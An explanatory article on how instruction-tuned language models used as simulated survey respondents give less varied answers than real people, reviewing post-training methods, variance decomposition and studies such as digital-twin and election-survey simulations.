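# Variance suppression and the "average persona" effect in instruction-tuned language models

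## Simulated people and the training that makes an assistant

A large language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Since about 2023, researchers and market-research firms have increasingly used these models as substitutes for survey respondents. They give the model a description of a person, ask it a question, and record the answer, often repeating this with thousands of descriptions. The answers are frequently more alike than real people's answers.

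Researchers describe this fault in two ways that are not equivalent. Variance suppression means that simulated answers to a question vary less than the answers of the human population they stand for. The average persona effect means that different simulated people give much the same answers, whatever age, country or politics their descriptions contain. Many researchers suspect that both come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, but most studies of simulated people have looked only at finished assistants, so they do not directly test whether that training is the cause.

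### Asking one model to be many people

The practice is usually called silicon sampling. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) describes it as a proposed cheaper and faster alternative to collecting survey data. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, list opinion estimation, market research and questionnaire pretesting among its uses. Among the evidence in its favour, they cite Argyle and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that a model reproduced attitude patterns from American surveys when given descriptions of the participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, hope for more ambitious uses, including simulated patients for psychiatrists to practise on, simulated pupils for testing a curriculum, and forecasts of how a population will respond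 to a policy before it is enacted.

All of these uses depend on the differences between people as much as on the average. A psychiatrist in training learns little from forty patients who describe their illness the same way. A government that wants to know who will resist a new tax gets no help from a simulated public in which everybody mildly approves.

A model can answer a survey question without a description of the respondent, and it does so tolerably well where people largely agree. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, across four surveys, that predictions made with a description were better on questions that divide people than on questions that do not. Without a description the pattern reversed, so describing the respondent helps more where opinion varies.

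Researchers call the description a persona prompt. Suchecki and Florès built theirs from the records of real participants in the European Social Survey, a large cross-national opinion survey. Their example begins "You are role-playing as a consumer with these attributes" and then lists a country (Poland), an age (47), a sex, a small town, fourteen years of education, paid work, a household of three, an income she is "coping" on and good health. Twenty-one lines about personal values follow, each with a recorded answer; for example, being rich is "a little like me" and caring for nature is "like me". The prompt then asks a question, such as how worried she is about climate change, with five options from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" and an instruction to return one of them word for word. Each request contains one persona and one question, and nothing carries over from earlier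 requests. With 14,000 personas and 15 questions, this gives 210,000 answers per model. A set of answers from one model under many persona prompts is called a simulated population.

Binz and colleagues wrote the persona description as a short interview, in which an interviewer asks for the person's age and the person gives it. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 attributes, from age and country to hobbies and criminal record, and removed impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, leaving 1,144 fictional people. Because fictional personas have no human counterparts, a researcher can only compare the shape of the whole simulated population with that of a human one. If a persona is copied from a real respondent, the researcher can also look up that person's own answer.

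### From text predictor to assistant

The first stage of training produces a base model, which learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. The training procedure compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model slightly to make that word more probable next time. The text comes from many authors who disagree with one another, so a model that predicts it well has to assign probability to many different continuations of a passage.

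A base model continues text, even when that text is a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to governors, executive orders and calendar trivia, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, completed the same sentence with Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped. Lambert adds that a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

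Post-training is everything that happens to the model after this first stage. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model still learns to predict the next word, but the text now consists of requests paired with good replies, and training typically counts only the errors in the replies. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern for later recipes, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of which other language models had generated.

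Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on people's judgements of answers instead of on example answers. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, so it can give any answer a single score. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert stresses that SFT corrects the model word by word towards one particular reply, while RLHF grades whole replies and also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

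Without a limit, this procedure would favour whatever the reward model scores highest, so RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty weight, β, sets the strength of this penalty, and a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. They also say that it preserves variety and prevents mode collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few of many acceptable answers. The designers of these methods therefore knew about the danger of mode collapse, at least for ordinary text.

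Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

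The newest common stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or an instruction that a program can verify was followed. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a fixed rule-based checker that replaces the learned reward model and returns one of two values. In this pure form, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A question about trust in one's neighbours has no correct answer to check, so any effect of this stage on simulated opinions would have to be a side effect of training on other tasks.

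In practice, developers mix these stages and use the labels loosely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, after a base stage whose first and longest part covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The team released the training data and the model from the end of each stage, which is rare and makes the family valuable for tracing where variety disappears. The "preferences" used to train it often don't come from humans. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), one part of the DPO stage consists of 125,000 pairs in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one. *Where does output diversity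 collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the last stage also differs from the standard method because it has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lambert says that leading commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training and that their makers do not publish the full details. A finding about "RLHF" in one model may therefore not apply to another model with the same label.

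### The claim and its names

The claim examined here is that post-training makes simulated populations less varied than the base model could have made them. Rafailov and colleagues give what may be the best short reason to suspect this, though they were not writing about surveys. They argue that a language model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its replies. A simulated population should assert the misconception about half the time, because half of the people it represents believe it.

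*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study of models that act on behalf of particular people, says that homogeneity can arise from post-training that selects for helpfulness, balance and reasonableness. It adds that the original training text may also contribute. Binz and colleagues go further and conclude that post-training makes models less accurate imitations of human behaviour. Their conclusion covers more than a loss of variety, since a model's responses can be varied and still inaccurate.

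Xiao and colleagues are more cautious, calling post-training a plausible but unproven contributor. All eight of their models had already been post-trained, so they lacked the comparison with base models that would settle the question. They also note that this comparison is difficult because a base model cannot reliably follow an instruction to play a person. If it plays the role badly, its answers may vary for reasons unrelated to the people in the prompts.

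The terminology is not settled. Xiao and colleagues use "persona collapse" to mean that a simulated population becomes homogeneous even though its personas differ. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) uses "variance collapse" for a narrowing of the distribution of answers, and also finds it in predictors that are not language models. "Homogenisation" and "homogeneity" are looser words for either. "Mode collapse" is an older term from research on an earlier kind of generative model. Xiao and colleagues distinguish it from persona collapse because in persona collapse the model receives many different descriptions that should produce different behaviour, and the differences disappear anyway. "Average persona" is an informal description with no recognised author.

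### What can vary

A model given the same persona prompt twice may answer differently the second time, because the software picks each word partly at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. This is called run-to-run variation. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable words, and at temperature zero the answer hardly changes. Similarly, a person who takes the same survey twice will not always tick the same boxes.

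Two 47-year-old Polish women with the same schooling and income may worry about the climate to different degrees, and may still differ if someone asks them again next month. In a survey, individuality means this kind of variation between people within a group. It is distinct from differences between groups, such as those between the average answers of Poles and Swedes, or of old and young people.

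A researcher can mistake random variation in a model's answers for differences between simulated people. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* compares ways of getting one model to simulate distinct individuals. Adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt increased diversity more than either persona prompts or temperature changes did. Shuffled text describes nobody, so the extra diversity did not come from a more accurate portrayal of anyone. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation that remains among real people after accounting for the persona's attributes, so repeating the questions did not recover the missing individual differences.

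Some studies are designed to separate variation between personas from variation within each persona. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models answered 30 questions about moral values ten times under each of 100 personas. The paper computes one score from the differences between the personas' average answers and another from how much each persona's answers varied across repeats.

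The arithmetic behind such a separation is the law of total variance. The variance of a set of answers is the average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. If Y is a person's answer and G the group the person belongs to, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G]).

Total variance equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group means. Applying the same decomposition inside each group splits the within-group variance into lasting differences between people and run-to-run variation. Repeated runs help separate these two. If a researcher averages M independent answers to each prompt, the run-to-run variance shrinks to 1/M of its size, while the differences between prompts stay the same. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result in a more general setting.

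Within-group variance is large among real people. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the persona's 31 attributes explained an average of 19% of the variance in human answers across the 15 questions. The other 81% reflects personal history, the circumstances of the moment and measurement error, none of which a persona prompt contains.

### Why spread is not enough

The simplest measure of variance suppression is the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the simulated answers to a question divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and a ratio below 1 means suppression. Suchecki and Florès report the ratio of the variances, which is the square of this number. Another common measure is entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are divided among the options. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, where p is the share of answers an option receives.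 Entropy is zero when everyone picks the same option and highest when every option is equally popular.

A small example shows what these measures can miss. Two groups of equal size answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first group, 40% answer 1, 30% answer 2, 20% answer 3 and 10% answer 4, which gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The second group is the mirror image, with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. The variance within each group is 1. Each group's mean is one point from the overall mean of 3, which adds another 1, so the total variance is 2. The table compares four simulated populations with these people.

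| Population | Group means | Standard deviation within groups | Total variance | Spread ratio | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.32 |
| Everyone answers 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone answers at their group's mean | 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| The groups answer 1 and 5 without exception | 1 and 5 | 0 | 4 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Everyone picks an option at random | 3 and 3 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 | 2.32 |

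When every simulated respondent gives the same answer, such as 3, the average persona effect is complete and any measure will detect it. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports this for eight survey questions, seven on ethical norms and one on immigration, where the standard deviation was exactly 0.00 in both simulated samples examined.

When everyone answers at their group's mean, all individual variation is gone, but the difference between the groups keeps the spread ratio at 0.71, which looks like a moderate loss. When the groups answer 1 and 5, there is still no individual variation, but the ratio rises to 1.41 and the simulated population looks more varied than the real one. Suchecki and Florès found something close to this in both models they tested. On whether obedience is the most important value for children to learn, the variation tied to the persona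 alone was about 1.2 times the entire variance of the human answers. Entropy cannot distinguish the population with a ratio of 0.71 from the one with a ratio of 1.41, because it ignores how far apart the options are.

Random answers match the humans perfectly on both measures. But the groups no longer differ, and every simulated person would give a new opinion if asked again.

In the table, the item mean, which is the average human answer to the question, is 3. A woman in the first group who answers 4 has an individual deviation of +1, the difference between her answer and the item mean. Her group's mean is 2, one point below the item mean, and her answer is two points above her group's mean. Her simulated counterpart answers 2 if the model gives everyone their group's mean, and 1 if it exaggerates the differences between groups. Both answers correctly place her group below the item mean,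 but neither reflects how she differs from her group.

A researcher therefore cannot diagnose the average persona effect from spread alone. They also have to check whether simulated people with the same description differ from each other, and whether those differences persist when the question is asked again. Where each persona has a human counterpart, the researcher can also correlate the simulated answers with the real ones, but this correlation may reflect only differences between groups. In the example, the answers of the population that uses only 1 and 5 correlate at 0.71 with those of the real people it represents, entirely because they reflect which group each person is in.

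## How far simulated answers spread compared with human answers

The first large test of simulated respondents compared groups rather than individuals, and the group-level results looked good. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "silicon sample" and drew most of their personas from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters. They turned each participant's record into a short first-person backstory, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-3, and recorded the model's probability of a Republican vote. For 2012, the average simulated probability of a vote for Mitt Romney was 0.391, compared with his 0.404 share among the real respondents. Counting a probability above one half as a Republican vote, simulated and real votes matched for 85% of people in 2012 and 89% in 2020.

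Those matches depended heavily on party loyalty, which the backstory included. The two votes agreed 97% of the time among strong partisans but only 53% of the time among independents in 2020, barely better than a coin toss. In a further study, Argyle and colleagues asked GPT-3 to predict one survey answer from eleven others. They checked only whether the answers were associated with one another as they are among real people, and stated that they did not evaluate the match for each individual. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) later compared different ways of setting up a silicon sample. The benchmark was how well one half of the human data predicted correlations in the other half. The set-ups that most often beat it used little or no demographic information, which makes it hard to attribute their success to portraying different people accurately.

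Bisbee and colleagues reported in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data?* (2024) that simulated answers varied less than human ones. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu found a more extreme case in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (2024). They ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, on GPT-3.5, a post-trained successor to GPT-3. They could analyse only eight of the studies, because in the other six the model's answers varied little or not at all between runs, even on politics, economic preferences and moral philosophy. They called this the "correct answer" effect because the model answered questions of opinion as uniformly as if they were questions of fact.

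A nearly uniform answer could still depend on the order of the options. In a questionnaire on moral values, the model chose a conservative political identity in 99.6% of runs. When Park and colleagues reversed the options, it chose a liberal one in 99.3%. In an exploratory follow-up, they changed the demographic details before the question, and the "correct answer" stayed the same. Most of their evidence comes from repeated runs, so it shows a lack of variation between runs. The follow-up comes closer to showing the average persona effect.

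### Digital twins of two thousand people

Researchers need many answers from the same people to learn how individuals differ and whether a model reproduces those differences. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected such answers for *Twin-2K-500* by surveying 2,058 Americans in four waves in early 2025. The survey took each person about two and a half hours in total. Its 500 questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on judgement. The last wave repeated 88 earlier questions, so researchers can also measure how consistently people answer.

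The team built a "digital twin" from each record by putting one real person's earlier answers in a model's prompt. They withheld that person's answers to the repeated questions and asked the twin to predict them. The main version, which used GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero, was 71.7% accurate. Random guessing scored 59.2%, and people reproduced their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins reached about 88% of human consistency.

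On several questions, however, the twins were almost unanimous where people were divided. One question described a flu that kills 10% of those it affects and a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. In a choice between two lotteries, every twin took the safer one, while the humans split. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54. The United Nations result has little to do with opinions, because the twins failed to imitate ignorance. But the humans' disagreement about the vaccine and the lotteries reflects different attitudes to risk and medicine.

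Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, known together as the Megastudy, with 164 outcomes on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Each twin, now usually GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.7, answered the same questions as its human. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Across people, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

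Peng and colleagues also ran the model with no personal information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.175 from the answers in this run and 0.252 from those of the people they represented. They conclude that the model's default answer pulls every twin towards it. Some of the difference between these distances arises because human answers contain random variation that neither set of simulated answers can match. Even so, a record of more than 500 answers moved the twins only modestly from the default. Twins with the full record were no more accurate than twins with 14 demographic facts (0.748 against 0.746), although the correlation rose from 0.145 to 0.197.

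### Three levels of fidelity

The two teams used the same people and the same kind of twin, yet one reported encouraging accuracy and the other a weak correlation. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain the difference by separating three things a simulated population can get right. Item-mean fidelity requires the average simulated answer to each question to match the average human answer. Distributional fidelity also requires the simulated answers to vary around that average as widely as human answers do, with the same distribution shape. Individual fidelity requires each simulated person to differ from the item mean in the way their human counterpart does.

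Meeting the second level does not guarantee meeting the third. Suppose four people answer 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a model predicts all four answers exactly. Reversing the order of the predictions, so that the person who said 1 gets the 5, leaves the mean at 3 and the spread unchanged. The predictions would still pass any test of the distribution, but each would be wrong for the person it was assigned to.

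Few researchers have tested how well simulated respondents match individual people. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents. They classed 35 as checking averages or other group-level results, 11 as checking distributions, and six as comparing predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. None of the six compared its model with the simplest baseline, which predicts the average answer for everyone.

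For that comparison, Ahn and colleagues used published predictions from Twin-2K-500, the Megastudy and the election survey. They generated their own predictions for a fourth dataset, SocSci210, which covers 210 social science experiments with more than 400,000 participants. The dataset's model, Socrates, had been further trained on human answers from 170 of the experiments, and they scored it on the other 40. Across all four datasets, they kept the questions with ordered answer scales and converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 100.

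The simulated averages tracked the human ones fairly well, with item means correlating at 0.774 over 133 Megastudy questions. The spread of the answers was not reproduced as well. The table gives the median spread ratio in each dataset, along with two measures of individual prediction.

| Dataset | Model | Median spread ratio | Individual deviations explained | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy |
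|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 0.49 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |

At a ratio of 0.63, simulated answers to the typical question had about 40% of the human variance. The SocSci210 figure overstates the simulated spread because it leaves out 28 outcomes on which every simulated participant gave the same answer. The simulated distributions also differed in shape from the human ones. Ahn and colleagues compressed the human answers to match the model's mean and spread, and the result still resembled the original human distributions more closely than the model's answers did. Skewness correlated with the human original at 0.754 for the compressed answers and 0.397 for the model's. Widening the spread of the simulated answers to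 match the human spread would therefore not reproduce the human distribution.

The next column shows the share of people's departures from the average that the predictions account for, which ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%. To calculate it, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human mean for each item from every human answer and every prediction, then squared the correlation between the two sets of differences. The association is small, but it depends on the persona. When the researchers reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the share never rose above 0.036%, compared with 4.44% for the correct pairing.

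Narrowing alone can't explain such low figures. If a model placed every person half as far from the item mean as they really were, the spread ratio would be 0.5, but the deviations would correlate perfectly and the share explained would be 100%. The models' answers varied less than people's, and the models also mostly failed to predict who would be above or below the average.

The twins could look good anyway because predictions with no spread can still score well in the accuracy columns. Accuracy here is roughly 100 minus the average distance between prediction and answer, but the details differ between datasets, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable. The item-mean prediction is the average of other participants' answers, so it ignores everything about the person and has no spread. It beat the model in every dataset. In the evaluation that Toubia and colleagues used, as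 reconstructed by Ahn and colleagues, the twins reached 89.0% of human consistency and the item mean reached 92.6%.

The item mean has an advantage because it is calculated from human answers to the same question, which a researcher who uses a model to avoid running a survey won't have. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to which method is more useful, but it does show that high accuracy is no evidence that a model captures differences between individuals. It also shows that a simulated population with no variation can score better than one with some, even though this kind of score should detect a lack of variation.

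### Stable views and passing noise

No description of a person could predict the accidental part of their answers. If most of the variation between people were accidental, the low figures would count less against the simulations. The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 can be used to test whether it is.

Let a person's deviation from the item mean be s + e the first time and s + e′ the second time. Here s is the stable signal, which both answers share, and e and e′ are noise. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other and to s, the covariance of the two deviations is simply the variance of s. With equally variable noise on both occasions, their correlation is therefore

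Var(s) / [Var(s) + Var(e)].

Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.612 over 49 questions that people answered twice, about four weeks apart. Stable signal thus makes up 61.2% of the variance in individual deviations, and noise makes up the other 38.8%. Even a perfect predictor would capture only the signal, so it could explain at most 61.2% of the variance in the answers. The Twin-2K-500 model explained 5.28%, about 9% of that maximum.

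"Stable" here means stable for a month, so a sincere change of mind in that time would count as noise, and an earlier answer remembered and repeated would count as stable. The share of variance due to noise also depends on the questions. It was 25% when people gave their own views on ten policies and 48% on the 29 questions outside the policy task.

The stable part itself has two components. Some people choose high numbers on nearly everything, and Ahn and colleagues call this general tendency the person signal. What remains is specific to the question: someone may be much keener than average on a carbon tax and much cooler than average on immigration. They call this the person-by-item signal. In full,

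answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise.

Of the 61.2 percentage points of stable variance, the general tendency accounts for 6.4 and question-specific views account for 54.8, about 8.5 times as much. Stable differences between respondents therefore come mostly from their views on particular questions.

The models did worst at predicting question-specific views. The Twin-2K-500 model recovered a tenth of this variation, compared with about a third of the general tendency. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the question-specific variation, so much of it is predictable in principle. The model recovered 13.4 of about 56 percentage points on the ten policy questions, but 0.4 of about 50 on the 29 questions outside the policy task. A record that includes party and ideology is much more useful for predicting someone's support for a policy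 than for predicting how they judge a gamble.

The remaining explanations for the shortfall are that the records lack the necessary information or that the model does not use what they contain. Ahn and colleagues do not settle which applies, although a simple regression trained on the same records and on other people's answers explained two to three times as much of the deviations as the model did.

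Longer descriptions helped, but not much. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's answers at temperature zero explained 0.10% of deviations with no personal information, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. Newer models did no better with the full record. GPT-5 reached 2.19% and Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%, though not at temperature zero. Further training on human answers widened the spread in the Megastudy but worsened the recovery of question-specific views.

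### An election survey with nearly the right spread

The election survey seems to be the exception. Its median spread ratio was 0.99, and its share of deviations explained was the highest of the four datasets. Both figures come from only four questions, about patriotism, party identification, interest in politics and ideology. The simulated answers spread less widely than the human ones on two questions and more widely on the other two, so a median near 1 does not mean each question had the right spread.

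GPT-3's predictions for individuals were just as uneven. They explained 21.4% of the variation in ideology and 18.8% in party identification, but 5.2% in political interest and 0.05% in patriotism. Argyle and colleagues had given the model each person's answers to the other survey questions, so it could use ideology and party identification to predict each other. No other answer was as informative about patriotism.

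The item mean still won, by 76.6 to 75.3, and the realistic spread is part of the reason. Suppose a model gets the item mean right and its answers vary as much as people's do, with variance σ². If r is the correlation between simulated and real deviations, the average squared error is

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2(1 − r)σ².

Predicting the item mean for everyone gives an average squared error of σ². A model with the full human spread does better only if r exceeds 0.5. An explained share of 10.8% corresponds to an r of about 0.33, which gives such a model an error of 1.34σ². The accuracy scores in the table use absolute rather than squared distances, so the threshold does not carry over exactly, but a model still scores worse if it often places the wrong people far from the average.

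Some of GPT-3's variation was also random. Argyle and colleagues drew its answers at a temperature of 0.7, while Ahn and colleagues scored the other three datasets at temperature zero. Random draws widen the distribution of answers without making any simulated person more like their human counterpart, and they can make predictions about individuals less accurate. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 with the full record explained 4.44% of individual deviations at temperature zero and 3.05% at its default setting.

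### A game in which the aim is to differ

Survey comparisons leave room for an excuse, namely that the persona did not contain enough information for the model to answer correctly. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran an experiment in which there was no correct answer to miss. They asked 301 people and 16 language models to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a disease. One group of participants simply had to give a valid answer. A second group earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, and a third for differing from one. (The models received the same rules in their prompts, without the money.)

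The agreement rate is the probability that two independently chosen answers are the same. Two equally popular answers would produce a rate of 50%, and ten would produce 10%. With no incentive to match or differ, people agreed 14% of the time and copies of the same model 58% of the time. Asked for a car manufacturer, the models named Toyota in 92% of their answers, while the most popular human choice, Ford, made up 29%. When the aim was to match, agreement rose to 31% among people and 72% among the models. When the aim was to differ, it fell to 4% among people but only to 27% among the models.

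The models adjusted to the task, and most could list close to a hundred valid answers in the open-ended categories when asked. When Ballestero and colleagues had them write out such a list and then pick from it at random, agreement fell to 12%. Raising the temperature to each model's maximum did not close the gap with people.

The researchers then told each of 14 models that it was playing for a person with a given gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education, using the details of 50 of their human participants in turn. Agreement rates moved towards the human ones, but the models still did significantly worse than people when the task was to differ. This is a stronger result than a narrow spread in a survey, because the task did not require knowing what a 50-year-old nurse would really say, only giving an answer that differed from those given for the other 49 people. But playing on someone's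 behalf is not quite the same as answering as that person, and five attributes describe a person only roughly. The experiment is better evidence that the models tend strongly towards a few answers than that they fail to portray particular people.

### A gap without a known cause

These studies show that simulated people usually vary less than real ones, and that the differences among them correspond only weakly to differences among the real people they represent. They do not explain why. Peng and colleagues describe their twins as shrunk towards a "base" model, but this is GPT-4.1 without a persona, which has already been trained as an assistant. They suggest that the slant in the twins' opinions could come from the original training text, RLHF, or the developer's standing instructions to the model. Their design cannot separate these possible causes for either the slant or the narrow spread.

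The temperature setting is another possible explanation. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 60% and "disagree" 40% will answer "agree" every time at temperature zero, even if the public divides exactly 60 to 40. A temperature of zero must account for some of the uniformity in the three datasets with low ratios. It can't account for all of it, because the 154 narrow outcomes in the Megastudy came from twins run at a temperature of 0.7.

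The table does not isolate the effect of post-training on spread. GPT-3 is the only one of the four models trained purely to predict text, and the only one with a spread close to the human one. But it also answered different questions, from prompts that contained closely related answers, at a higher temperature, and any of these differences could have widened its distribution. To isolate the effect, a researcher has to give one model the same questions and personas before and after post-training, and sample the answers in the same way both times.

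## How much narrowing any predictor would show

A persona leaves out most of what makes people differ, and the best guess at a stranger's answer from a short description is usually close to the average. Simulated answers might therefore be narrow because the descriptions contain little information, rather than because of training. If so, a careful statistician working from the same descriptions would produce narrow answers too.

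### The arithmetic of a best guess

Let Y be a person's answer, X the persona and f(X) the prediction made from it. The average squared error of the prediction splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²].

The first part is the disagreement among people who share a description, which no prediction can reduce. The second part is zero when f(X) equals E[Y | X], the mean answer of everyone who fits the description. A predictor that minimises squared error therefore returns this conditional mean.

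By the law of total variance, the variance of the conditional means is the part of the human variance that the persona explains. If the persona explains a share R² of the variance, the best predictor has a spread ratio of √R². A persona that explains 10% of the variance therefore gives a ratio of about 0.32, even for the best predictor. For this predictor, √R² is also the correlation between its predictions and the real answers, so the spread ratio and the correlation should be equal.

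A model could instead draw each answer at random from the correct distribution for people who fit the persona. Its answers would then vary as much as human answers do, both between personas and within each one, so the spread ratio would be 1. But it would predict individuals less accurately. If the persona explains 10% of the variance in human answers, the correlation falls from 0.32 to 0.10, and the average squared error doubles from 0.9 to 1.8 times the human variance.

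Training on text favours the second kind of model. The penalty in training a base model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If the model learned those frequencies perfectly and the software sampled from them at temperature 1, a persona with little information would cause no narrowing.

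Temperature zero produces a third kind of predictor, which reports the most likely answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group would answer yes. A predictor that reports the conditional means, 0.6 and 0.4, has a spread ratio of 0.2. One that reports the most likely answer predicts yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, so its ratio is 1. If 55% of the second group would answer yes, it would predict yes for everyone and its ratio would be 0. Reporting the most likely answer can thus erase differences between groups or inflate them, depending on whether the groups' shares fall on the same side of 50%.

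### Checking the arithmetic on European survey data

Ordinary statistical predictors largely follow the formula. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) used a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of all 27 EU countries on artificial intelligence and work. It combined the questions into three indices and predicted each respondent's score from personal details such as occupation, education and trust in institutions. Four language models received these details as text, at a temperature of 0.5. Four supervised methods, which learn from examples with known answers, received them as a table, along with other respondents' real scores. The results below are for the index of general attitudes to AI, with two of the supervised methods at the top.

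| Predictor | Correlation with real scores | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (a linear regression) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | 1.33 |

Across all three indices, the supervised methods had correlations between 0.46 and 0.54 and spread ratios between 0.45 and 0.55. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues conclude that a compressed distribution is not unique to language models and does not prove failure.

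The language models' answers usually varied less than people's but, unexpectedly, more than the formula predicts. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and index, the spread ratio exceeded the correlation by at least a third. Random sampling probably explains little of the excess, because changing the temperature to 0.2 or 1.0 made only a limited difference in the three models tested this way. The one combination that came close to the formula was Claude's answers on concrete uses of AI at work, with a correlation of 0.36 and a ratio of 0.38. Claude still didn't predict these answers well, because its average was about a quarter of a point too low on a four-point scale.

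### The digital twins again

The same comparison is possible for Twin-2K-500, where researchers built digital twins from people's earlier survey answers. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns, to the records behind the twins. For each question, they trained it on some participants' answers and tested it on others'. It explained 15.35% of individual deviations, which implies a spread ratio of about 0.39. The language model explained 5.28%, which implies a ratio of about 0.23, but its median spread ratio was 0.58.

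The twins' answers therefore varied less than real people's, but more than the twins' ability to predict individuals justified. If the two figures applied to the same question, someone whom the model placed ten points above the average would on average be only four points above it (0.23 divided by 0.58 is 0.40). Much of the model's spread is either assigned to the wrong people or exaggerates real differences from the average. Sampling is not a good explanation here either, because these predictions came from runs at temperature zero, but choosing the most likely option could be, for the reason given above.

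Further training on human answers widened the gap between the spread of the model's answers and the spread its information would justify. In a version that the Twin-2K-500 team had fine-tuned on some participants' answers, the median ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.72, but the model explained only 0.89% of the deviations, which would justify a ratio of about 0.09.

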